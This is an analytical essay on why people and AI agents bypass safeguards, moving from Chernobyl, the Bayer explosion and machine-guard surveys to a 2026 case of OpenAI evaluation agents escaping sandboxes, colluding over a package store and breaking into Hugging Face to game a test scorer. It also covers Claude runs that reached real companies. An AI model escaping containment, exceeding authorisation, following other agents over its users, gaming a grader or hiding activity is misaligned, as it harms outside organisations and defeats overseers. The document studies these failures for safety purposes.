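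The commission explained that decision as a result of pressure to finish the test. It described a system of rewards and penalties that favoured electricity production over safety, and attributed certain violations to a long-standing habit of reaching the set goal "at all costs". This reads more as a judgement on the industry than as a finding about that night. The circumstances fit the explanation, though they don't prove what the people in the control room were thinking. The test was part of a series that went back four years, it was already running about nine hours late, and the reactor was about to close for maintenance, so abandoning the attempt would probably have meant waiting for another shutdown.

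### The explosion at Bayer CropScience

On the night of 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its findings in *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

The vessel, called a residue treater, disposed of leftover methomyl, a toxic insecticide, by breaking it down in hot solvent, which gives off heat. Operators were supposed to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it to about 135 °C before adding the waste, so that the methomyl would break down as it arrived. The written procedure included a warning that methomyl added to a cold vessel would accumulate and could all react together once the temperature rose.

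Three interlocks enforced the sequence by keeping the feed valve shut if the vessel was too cold, its pressure was too high, or the liquid was not circulating. During the August start-up, operators bypassed the temperature interlock. Programmers installing a new control system had also left the circulation interlock bypassed.

Some operators had got into the habit of bypassing the interlocks because, in their experience, the heater could not quite bring the solvent up to the required temperature. They started the feed about five degrees early so that the heat of the reaction would make up the difference. This had evidently worked before. In August 2008, however, they skipped the solvent and the heating altogether. At about 4 a.m. an operator began feeding waste into a nearly empty vessel, and some 14 hours later the contents were still only 60 to 65 °C, about seventy degrees below the required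 temperature.

The waste also contained much more methomyl than usual, up to 40% instead of 22%, because a fault earlier in the process had stopped the methomyl from forming crystals and left it dissolved. When workers found no crystals, they wrongly concluded that the plant had not yet made any methomyl. Laboratory samples showed that it had, but the staff, busy with other faults, did not look at the results. Nobody sampled the vessel itself. The day shift's outside operator did not know the vessel was in use because the night shift had not mentioned it.

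At about 10.25 p.m. a pressure alarm sounded. The control room operator suspected a blocked vent, a common fault on the old vessel, and asked two colleagues to check. The vessel exploded as they approached. Debris struck the shield around a nearby tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, but the tank did not rupture. Officials told more than 40,000 people to stay indoors.

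The plant was under pressure to restart, though no manager had set a deadline. Stocks of methomyl were running low while demand for the pesticide made from it was rising. The start-up was also using fresh solvent faster than expected, so the operators wanted the solvent recovery system running quickly. The residue treater was the last stage of that system. Staff told investigators they were looking forward to getting back to their normal routine.

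The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that bypassing the interlocks had "directly resulted in" the runaway reaction. It also blamed untested equipment, poor training and overly concentrated waste, but a working temperature interlock would have kept that waste out of the cold vessel whatever had gone wrong upstream. The Board is less clear about how the operators bypassed it. It describes a password that they did not have in one passage and blames the lack of password control in another.

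In 2005 a Bayer team studying the plant's hazards considered a runaway reaction in this vessel and decided that no further protection was necessary, partly because the temperature interlock would "function as intended". The team also noticed that operators could make unauthorised changes to the control system, but recommended nothing to prevent them. It apparently did not know about the heater, which gave operators a reason to make such changes.

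### Circumvention, error and hindsight

Bypassing the temperature interlock meets all four conditions for goal-driven circumvention. The interlock blocked a task the operators had to finish, they knew about it, they bypassed it to get the unit running, and nothing suggests that they wanted an explosion. Federal agents ruled out a crime within five days. The operators believed there was little methomyl in the system, so they may well have thought the risk was small. That affects how much blame they deserve, but not whether the bypass counts as goal-driven circumvention.

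The programmers left the circulation interlock bypassed, but the Board gives no sign that they did so to get a job done. They may have forgotten to restore it, which would be an error. The valve's two interlocks were therefore probably disabled for different reasons. A stricter attitude to rules might have kept the other interlock working, but someone needed to check the system before the restart to catch this one.

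At Chernobyl, most of the acts that INSAG-1 condemned fail the first condition, because no restriction prohibited them. The staff blocked the turbine signal because their procedures told them to. They isolated the emergency cooling with the chief engineer's permission, although he had approved it for a test and not for an afternoon and evening of ordinary operation. The breach of the rod-margin limit on the morning of 25 April probably qualifies, but it caused no harm. The breach that night contributed to the explosion, but it qualifies only if the operators knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, that they had crossed the limit.

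The clearest example may be the decision to run the test at 200 megawatts. The staff knew what power level the plan required but could not reach it, so they changed the plan without approval in order to finish. They bypassed a check on changes to the test, not a safety device. Chernobyl is thus a fair example of people putting a task ahead of a procedure, though people usually cite it as a disaster caused by disabled safety devices, which it illustrates poorly.

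Hindsight caused much of the error in the original account. After the reactor exploded, it was easy to mistake any disabled protection for a cause and any unsafe action for a violation of the rules. The supposed violation of a 700-megawatt limit is the clearest example, because no such limit existed at the time. INSAG rightly remarked in 1992 that there should have been one. Even INSAG-7 and its annexes disagree about whether isolating the emergency cooling was a violation, though both were written with access to the procedures.

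The Chemical Safety Board also knew the outcome when it investigated, but its finding is less exposed to hindsight bias. An investigator can guard against that bias by asking what the rules said on the day before the accident and what the people involved could see at the time. Bayer's written procedure had warned of a runaway reaction before anyone started the feed, and an interlock kept the valve shut until the operators bypassed it. The operators at Chernobyl, by contrast, had a number that arrived late from a computer 50 metres away and a limit whose real purpose nobody had explained to them.

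## Why workers bypass safeguards, and how often

Investigators studied Chernobyl and the Bayer plant because both had exploded, so we can learn little from either case about how often workers bypass safeguards on an ordinary day. Accident statistics are little help either. Germany's did not record whether anyone had bypassed a safeguard, and in 2003 the country's industrial accident insurers began studying how often workers did so and why. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("Tampering with protective devices on machines"; Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reported the results for the insurers' federation, the HVBG.

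### What the 37% measures

The researchers used two questionnaires. In 2004 they gave a short one to the insurers' inspectors and to people on training courses, and got 940 back. About 65% came from inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest from managers and other plant staff. A longer questionnaire covered 202 cases of bypassed safeguards. Inspectors completed it when they found one on a routine visit or when staff pointed one out. These cases are useful for studying motives but not frequency, because a machine entered the sample only if someone had already bypassed its safeguard.

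The short questionnaire produced the study's best-known figure, 37%, but later accounts differ on what it is a percentage of. A press release on the website of the DGUV, the umbrella body that succeeded the HVBG, applies it to "all stationary industrial machines". DGUV's *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* gives the figure as around a third of safety devices, and a later DGUV report gives it as over a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines.

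The original questions, which the DGUV publishes as an annex, asked respondents to estimate what percentage of protective devices on machines were permanently bypassed, and what percentage temporarily. The average answers were 14.1% and 22.7%, which add up to just under 37%. The figure is therefore a share of devices, not of machines, and it is based on expert opinion rather than an inspection of a sample of machines. The questions did not mention metalworking; that description comes from the firms where the respondents worked or which they inspected. "A third" is the same result rounded down.

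The share of devices bypassed can differ from the share of machines affected. If two machines have three guards each and two of the six guards are out of action, that is a third of the guards, but it could affect half the machines or all of them. The 37% also includes temporary bypassing, so even if the estimates were right, an inspector who arrived unannounced would find fewer than 37% of devices out of action.

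DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) calls the result a "valid estimate", which seems generous. Inspectors see many workshops, but staff can often undo a bypass before an inspector arrives. Inspectors may also remember bad workshops better than good ones. Individual answers varied widely, and safety specialists inside firms gave a lower total (32%) than the inspectors did (38%).

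DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) gives a newer estimate, that safeguards were bypassed on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. These are average estimates from 839 people, most of them safety professionals, who answered a survey between 2020 and 2022. The DGUV advertised the survey at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and on social media.

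The drop from 37% to 27% is weak evidence that bypassing declined, because the later survey asked about machines instead of devices and covered many industries. In wood and metalworking, the closest match to the earlier sample, the estimate was 39.6% of machines. Most respondents (57%) believed that bypassing had declined over the previous decade, but they were relying on memory.

The evidence on accidents is weaker still. The 940 respondents in 2004 attributed an average of 24.8% of machine accidents to bypassing, but their answers varied so much that the standard deviation was almost as large as the average. Hofmann (2022) still uses the estimate in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, writing that experts assume about a quarter of accidents on stationary machines happen "solely" because of bypassing. The original question did not include the word "solely". *Bypassing and defeating protective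 devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) also mistakenly gives 34% as the share of accidents due to bypassing, when that figure is the estimated share of firms that tolerate it.

At least 27 accidents had happened on the 202 machines in the case study, but bypassing did not necessarily cause them, and the study had no comparison group. In the later survey, about a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by bypassing at a firm where they worked or that they supervised. Bypassing clearly injures people, but nobody has measured what share of accidents it causes.

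### What workers gain

The short questionnaire also asked why people bypass safeguards. Respondents answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted the 1,605 reasons they gave:

| Reason | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Saving time | 353 |
| Convenience | 238 |
| Pressure of time or performance targets | 226 |
| Poor ergonomics of the machine or safeguard | 177 |
| Making particular tasks, such as set-up, easier | 153 |
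| Making the work easier in general | 122 |
| Raising output | 118 |
| Not knowing or not thinking about the danger | 99 |
| Ignoring or underestimating the risk | 80 |
| Organisational obstacles | 19 |
| Other | 20 |

Time and output account for 43% of the reasons, and ignorance or neglect of the danger for only 11%. Safety specialists refer to the time or ease a user gains by disabling a safeguard as the incentive to defeat it. In the 68 of the 202 cases with an estimate, clearing a fault with the safeguard working would have taken 59% longer on average than with it bypassed, though a few extreme answers raised that average. Setting up the bypass took about 12 minutes. If a fault takes ten minutes to clear with the safeguard bypassed, the bypass saves about six minutes per fault, so clearing two faults makes up for the setup time.

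Operators also bypassed safeguards for reasons other than speed. Of ten possible drawbacks of the safeguards, blocking the view of the work scored highest. In about 9% of cases, the stated benefit of bypassing was that the job required it. Only 3% of operators regarded bypassing as a sporting challenge.

Some of these "operators' reasons" are inspectors' guesses, because inspectors filled in the section addressed to the operator in 96 of the 202 cases and had the operator's help in only 22 of those. But the later survey is consistent with them. Asked when bypassing was most common, 63% of respondents chose troubleshooting and fault clearance, and about half chose set-up or repair. In those tasks somebody has to get close to the machine or watch it move, so a designer can often predict where bypassing will occur by asking which jobs the safeguard obstructs.

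### Barcode checks in hospitals

Hospitals have better records of what people actually do. Many require a nurse to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine, so a computer can check the patient, drug, dose, route and time. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied these checks at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, joined hospital meetings and analysed computer logs.

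The study identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. Some nurses gave a medicine without scanning the patient, or recorded a dose before the patient had swallowed it. The causes included torn labels, missing wristbands, failing batteries, unreliable wireless connections, emergencies, and computer carts that did not always fit into patients' rooms. The logs covered one month at four of the hospitals and contained 307,698 administrations of medicine. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medicines they charted and for 4.2% of the patients.

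The 10.3% figure measures how often nurses recorded a medicine without the computer's confirmation. The true rate of circumvention could be lower, because the software let nurses continue without a matching scan if they gave a reason. A torn label may be a good reason, and an override for it is permitted, so it isn't circumvention. The true rate could also be higher, because some workarounds leave a record that looks like a proper scan.

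Skipping the scan probably makes errors more likely. In the hospital study *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration*, nurses made errors with 13.0% of scanned medicines and 19.5% of unscanned ones, and every potentially harmful error involved an unscanned medicine. Some of this difference may have arisen because the medicines that nurses could not scan were harder to give correctly.

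*Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* reports that observers at 16 English hospital trusts compared 2,008 infusions with local policy and found at least one deviation in 961 (48%). The rate ranged from 9.9% to 100% across trusts. But the deviations include forgotten paperwork, and a stricter policy gives staff more ways to deviate. Direct observation does not rely on opinion, as the German surveys did, but it does not show which deviations were deliberate.

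### Drift under pressure

A survey can show that saving time is a common motive, but not why small shortcuts turn into dangerous ones. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offered an explanation based on decades of research into industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He pictured work as moving within a space with three limits: the point beyond which costs make the firm fail, the point beyond which the work takes more effort than people will accept, and the limit of safe performance.

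Inside those limits, people have a good deal of freedom in how they do a job, and they experiment. Managers press for efficiency and workers look for the easier way, so the methods that last tend to be cheaper or easier. Both pressures push work away from the limits of cost and effort, and therefore towards the limit of safety. Safety campaigns push the other way, but people feel cost and effort every day and may not find out exactly where the safety limit lies until they cross it.

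Suppose a crew needs ten minutes to stop a machine, clear a jam and restart it. Someone discovers that leaving a guard open saves four minutes. Nothing bad happens, and the others start doing the same. Output rises, the manager raises the target to match, and a crew that closes the guard now misses it. The next person who wants to save time starts from the new method rather than the one in the manual.

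Drift can also involve people who never meet. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and schedule had each tried to save money or time, and none of them could see how the others had already reduced the margin of safety. Similarly, a factory worker who bypasses one interlock may be relying on another that somebody else has disabled.

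The German cases may show some drift. When people had bypassed a safeguard for a particular task, 69% of the time they did not restore it for automatic operation, although restoring it was usually quick, so a measure meant for set-up became the normal way to run the machine. But Rasmussen's evidence came partly from major accidents, which makes drift look more inevitable than it may be, because firms that felt the same pressure and stopped in time do not appear in accident reports.

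### When nothing goes wrong

Drift is harder to stop when each step doesn't look dangerous to the people taking it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why it may not in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

The design of the shuttle's booster rockets did not allow for hot gas eroding the rubber rings that sealed the joints. After a flight in 1981, engineers found erosion on one ring. They treated it as a warning, analysed it, decided that enough of a safety margin remained and formally accepted the risk. The next shuttle returned safely. Erosion now counted as normal, so when worse erosion appeared, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this process the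 normalisation of deviance.

Vaughan did not think that NASA's managers had knowingly broken the rules. They had followed the official procedure for accepting risks, so their conduct was not goal-driven circumvention. But normalisation can begin with circumvention and end without it, because the first worker to bypass a guard knows what it is for, while a newcomer may assume that the machine is meant to run with the guard open. In about 15% of the German cases, the safeguard was already out of action when the operator first used the machine, and about 5% of operators did not know that anyone had bypassed it.

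Apfeld and colleagues describe a similar process in individual workers, who go from "nothing happened a thousand times" to "nothing ever happens". On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors and safety specialists rated the danger from the bypasses at 4.2 on average, while operators rated it at 2.5. This difference fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not follow anyone over time. Workers who bypass safeguards may have thought the danger was small to begin with.

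Taking a shortcut repeatedly without injury is weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose a shortcut injures someone once in every 10,000 uses, and a worker takes it 1,000 times a year. The worker has about a 90% chance of getting through a year unhurt, but only a 5% chance of getting through a thirty-year career unhurt. After one year without injury, the worker can hardly distinguish this shortcut from a harmless one.

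The Bayer operators' habit of starting the feed early may have reassured them in the same way before the night they skipped the heating altogether.

### Supervisors who know

Bypassing often happens with a supervisor's knowledge. In the DGUV's later survey, 50.7% of respondents said a superior had known about a case in their firm, and 16.9% gave a clear no. Where superiors tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. The relative gap was wider for permanent bypassing, at 10.9% against 5.7%. Accidents were also about twice as common, at 36.8% against 17.9%. These figures seem to be the share of respondents who knew of an accident caused by bypassing.

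The DGUV concludes that managers have an immense influence. That is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. The same person supplied both answers, and an accident may reveal that a supervisor knew. Small firms also had more bypassing and more supervisors who knew about it, so part of the difference may come from their older equipment, tighter budgets or something else about them. Sometimes the machine may be the cause, since a supervisor whose crew cannot set up a press with the guard closed will probably tolerate an open one.

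The 2006 study helps explain why tolerance would matter. In almost 60% of its cases the firm tolerated bypassing, and in 14% operators were expected to do it. 83% of operators thought the firm benefited from it. Where a firm tolerates bypassing, workers can work faster without penalty and supervisors benefit from the output without ordering the bypass, although their silence does not make it an authorised change.

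Tolerating a bypass also hides the problem that led to it. Apfeld and colleagues point out that as long as a bypass keeps a troublesome machine running, the buyer hears no complaints and has nothing to report to the manufacturer.

### Does "violation" blame the wrong people?

Many safety researchers dislike calling such acts violations, because the word blames workers when the fault often lies in the design. Rasmussen argued that people practically never follow rules to the letter. Rule writers cannot foresee every local condition, and they often write a rule for one task when the worker is juggling several. Civil servants can even strike by following every rule exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by following established practice, and punish that person. Koppel and colleagues likewise describe workarounds as typically a response to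 deficient systems or workflows.

The German study gives this objection a good deal of support. Its technical chapter, published by the DGUV, examined 100 machines on which people had bypassed safeguards during automatic operation. Sixty offered no safe way to make the manual adjustments the work required. More than half of the whole sample dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main explanation. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the operators how to bypass the safeguard.

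But the other 40 machines did have a safe method, and people bypassed their safeguards anyway. Another chapter of the report gives a lower share of machines without a safe method, 30 to 40%, so the lack of one would explain even less of the bypassing. Bad design may still explain part of the rest, since a safe method can be slow or block the view. Even then, the worker can choose between a slower job and a more dangerous one, unlike a worker whose machine has no safe method.

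The objection is right about blame, and often about the remedy, but it does not show that the act was unintentional. This matters for prevention. An engineer who treats bypassing as a kind of error will tend to offer more training and clearer warnings, but about 90% of the operators in the German cases already knew that a safeguard on their machine had been bypassed.

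## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Inspectors filled in many of the German questionnaires on the operators' behalf, so some of our account of those workers' motives is guesswork. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left a fuller record. Modern language models work through a problem in writing before they act, and OpenAI had kept this writing, called a chain of thought, for more than a thousand of the agents. It includes remarks about the task, the rules and whether to carry on. These remarks are an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but investigators of factory accidents have had nothing comparable.

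### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations that it had paused after an earlier security problem. Tens of thousands of agents began work on ExploitGym, the test of hacking ability, each in its own sandbox and meant to work alone. Greenblatt and two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, later reconstructed what happened. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

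The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package store that OpenAI ran. They all shared the store, and some noticed traces of other agents in it. Some also used flaws in it to reach the internet. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the store, and others found it and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store as an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

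Each task required the agent to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into a target program. Within four hours, the agents on the board had a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They spent the next few days looking for a way to make a cheat pass that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it, so they could have submitted the flags as soon as they had them.

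That search led the agents to attack Hugging Face, which they inferred might hold material related to the tests. OpenAI gives dates for the main steps. On 9 July an agent took control of a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and agents later used it as a base. On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose production credentials, and that afternoon one ran its own commands inside the company's systems.

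Most agents left the board's other projects. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents joined in all. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to holding administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's databases, private network and messaging system. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

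At about 1.30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion from end to end. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about activity inside its network.

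### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. They also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they had not wanted to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected some drafting decisions, but the investigators stood by their findings.

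The first set of records OpenAI provided was badly incomplete. It held about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test the set, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing from the set, and OpenAI's own check suggested that it held only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated the test with 100 messages, they found the likely author of 99. Some transcripts still had gaps, and at least 7% contained false entries that agents had planted, though the false entries the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

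Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the three investigators could not read them all. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately. Its errors probably made the agents look better than they were, so we should be most cautious about the evidence that the agents meant no harm.

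### The assigned task

The first condition for goal-driven circumvention is that a restriction stands between the actor and an assigned task. Each agent was told to break into one target program using one specified flaw, and would fail if it used any other approach. Although the task was to hack something, the instructions did not extend to Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

It is less obvious which restriction blocked the agents. OpenAI had limited their network access, separated them from one another and prescribed the method. Hugging Face had its own access controls. But most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and many were probably impossible. Access to Hugging Face would not have made those target programs breakable by the prescribed method, so it could only have helped an agent get a pass it had not earned.

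A human equivalent would be a mechanic who cannot repair a car's brakes and breaks into the inspector's office to find out how to get the car through its inspection. Whether he did this to finish his job depends on whether finishing means satisfying whoever checks the work or making the brakes work. The first reading seems better here, because the agents wanted a pass for the task OpenAI had given them and had no other evident use for the scorer. But it stretches the class, because the agents would have ended up with a false test result, whereas the Lerwick supervisor would have had a working palletiser.

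### What the agents knew

The agents' actions are part of the evidence that they knew about the restrictions. On 9 July an agent tried to reach the internet directly, and when OpenAI's network controls blocked it, the agent found a way round them. On 10 July several agents asked for access to private datasets on Hugging Face. A few received it, while others got no reply and started looking for another way in. Not all the requests were honest. One agent made its request from a stolen account that it chose because the account looked well established.

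The chains of thought are more explicit. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Greenblatt and colleagues found that agents often made such remarks. They found no agent that had honestly mistaken the attack for an intended part of the test.

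This finding comes from a search of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so we do not know what percentage "often" represents or how many of the 700 agents had such a thought. Agents frequently joined whichever project was under way without much deliberation, and there is weaker evidence that those agents knew they were out of bounds.

Some agents might also have believed they had permission. Once on the board, they received assignments from other agents, and one OpenAI researcher suggested that training in teamwork had taught them to follow such requests. An agent that believed a message on the board was an instruction from its user would have made an honest mistake, like the agent that thinks a deadline has replaced an approval rule.

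At least one case does not fit that explanation well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, writing that the user had asked it to attack the test target and not an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and carried on, although it had just worked out correctly what its user had authorised. The Oregon mill worker who used the override switch was following the people who ran the mill, whereas this agent was following another agent with no more authority than it had.

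### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

To find out why agents joined, the investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that began taking part during the busiest hour for joining, between 8 and 9 a.m. on 11 July. It recorded every reason that each agent gave:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
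| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the model labeled the reason as the scorer for about 60 agents and as solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

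The result still changed the accepted explanation. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and said they had gone to Hugging Face to get one. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, had expected the same thing before the investigation began. But the agents already had the flags, and most were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could get a cheat past it. In August OpenAI still named looking up solutions as a primary driver, but also described the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. Under either explanation the break-in was a means of passing the test, so both satisfy the third condition.

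The third and fourth rows of the table are harder to interpret because an ordinary intruder would also collect credentials and look around. Agents often had no clear idea of how access to Hugging Face would help them. The agent that first ran commands there hoped to find records relevant to its own task, but also thought the access could "help broader ecosystem", and OpenAI quotes another that wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." That second agent's actions had little remaining connection to its own task, but it was still working for a group whose members wanted to pass the same test, as a worker might bypass a guard to help the whole shift meet its target. But if an agent gathers access because access tends to be useful, it might continue after the test is finished.

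Cancelling the task partway through would have shown whether the agents still sought the access, but nobody did this. The closest thing to such a test happened by chance, when one of the board's main organisers sent agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems might also be running the target programs. They found no connection, and the organiser then seemed to stop pursuing the attack. We would expect this if access was only a means to completing the task. But this is a single case, and the organiser's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Activity around Hugging Face fell generally on 12 July, but so many agents had just stopped running that we can infer little about motive from the fall.

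### Scruples that rarely mattered

None of the reasons in the table is a wish to damage Hugging Face. Some agents refused to take part. One saw that another agent had uploaded malicious files, called this malicious activity and stayed away. OpenAI quotes an agent that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." It also reports that a few agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Another agent found it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, because of the ethical risk, but it kept using the stolen credentials for other things.

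In the best-documented case, an agent found that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into. It considered politely asking the owner of a private dataset for access, but worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). It asked the board for consent or a veto, and obeyed when another agent vetoed the email. The veto appears under the same name as the agent that had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and later worked out the first way into the company's servers. The same agent may therefore have objected to manipulating a person while being willing to help break into a company.

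The investigators concluded that such scruples rarely limited what the agents did, and the 90% participation rate supports this. But the refusals show that the model could recognise the problem and act on it, so the other agents were not simply incapable of seeing it.

Whether the agents meet the fourth condition depends on what counts as wanting the harm. Hugging Face's access controls exist to stop outsiders from reading private data, and the agents wanted to read private data. But they meet the condition because they were after information about a test and seem to have had no interest in Hugging Face's losing control of its data. The fitter who forced open another crew's toolbox likewise wanted what the safeguard protected, not the owner's loss.

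The agents look worse than the Lerwick supervisor on the Model Penal Code's scale of fault. The supervisor took a risk that the machine would restart. When an agent wrote that it had no authority to enter Hugging Face and then entered, the unauthorised access was a certainty rather than a risk. If we apply the Code's terms to software at all, the agent caused that harm knowingly, like the plant manager who disconnects the smoke filter. The further consequences, such as private data becoming public, are closer to recklessness.

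The agents could also have told someone. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, none of which went through with it. One agent noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user. Avoid use secrets." Others reported their concerns to the message board, as if that were the proper place to report them.

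The agents had no obvious way to report a problem during the test, but they didn't look for one either. Over the same few days they found several ways to communicate with one another and reach the outside world, and at least one of them knew it could send email. The lack of a reporting channel therefore probably doesn't explain why all 700 stayed silent. It seems more likely that telling a human hardly ever occurred to them. Failing to report is not part of the definition of goal-driven circumvention, and factory workers who bypass machine guards seldom report themselves. But even a worker who hides his own shortcut might be expected to speak up if he saw hundreds of colleagues break into another company.

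### By-product or warning

OpenAI regarded the intrusion as a by-product of the tests. In its technical report, it described the circumstances as an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. In its shorter account of the same day, the company called the behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

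Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, judged the incident far more severe than any previously public misalignment incident. It involved more than a thousand agents working together for days, while a typical case six months earlier involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. Cotra put it more than halfway from those earlier cases to AI systems taking control, and thought that within six months agents might be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That forecast depends on how quickly several trends continue, and Cotra acknowledged that these agents had not tried very hard to hide from people.

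The two accounts differ less about motive than their language suggests. "By-product" describes why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and most of the investigators' evidence supports it, but it doesn't describe how serious the attack was. The Lerwick supervisor nearly died from injuries that were a by-product of clearing a blockage.

Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the incident OpenAI's "accidental cyberattack". The word "accidental" fits OpenAI, which did not want its agents to attack anyone, but not the agents themselves, which chose their target, divided up the work and in many cases noted that they had no permission.

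OpenAI's claim that the scenario was an outlier is harder to accept, because parts of it had happened before. According to OpenAI's chronology, an agent looking for a missing file on 13 May used a Hugging Face credential that someone had exposed online. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project found six more and used them to create a repository on the site. Agents had also been leaving one another messages in the package store since 12 May, eight weeks before the attack.

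## Agent incidents at the edge of the definition

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down that they had no permission, which makes them fairly easy to classify. Five other cases from 2026 are harder, and in each one a different part of the definition doesn't clearly apply.

### Real companies mistaken for part of a test

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records for agents that had reached the internet from tests meant to be offline. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into another machine and retrieve hidden data. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no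 internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

By September, Anthropic had counted four incidents. It had scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, from noze, puts the total at seven runs.

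An agent that breaks into a fictional company during a hacking exercise is doing its task, because getting past the company's defenses is part of the exercise. If Claude sincerely mistook a real company for a fictional one, its break-in would be an error. It would not meet the second condition for goal-driven circumvention, because Claude did not know it had met a restriction that anyone wanted to keep. Claude also did not break a rule merely by going online, since the prompt described the machine as having no internet access but included no rule against using it.

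The three models in the July review responded differently to signs that their targets were real. One, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, treating everything as simulated. Late in the run, it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped, as we would expect if it had made an honest mistake.

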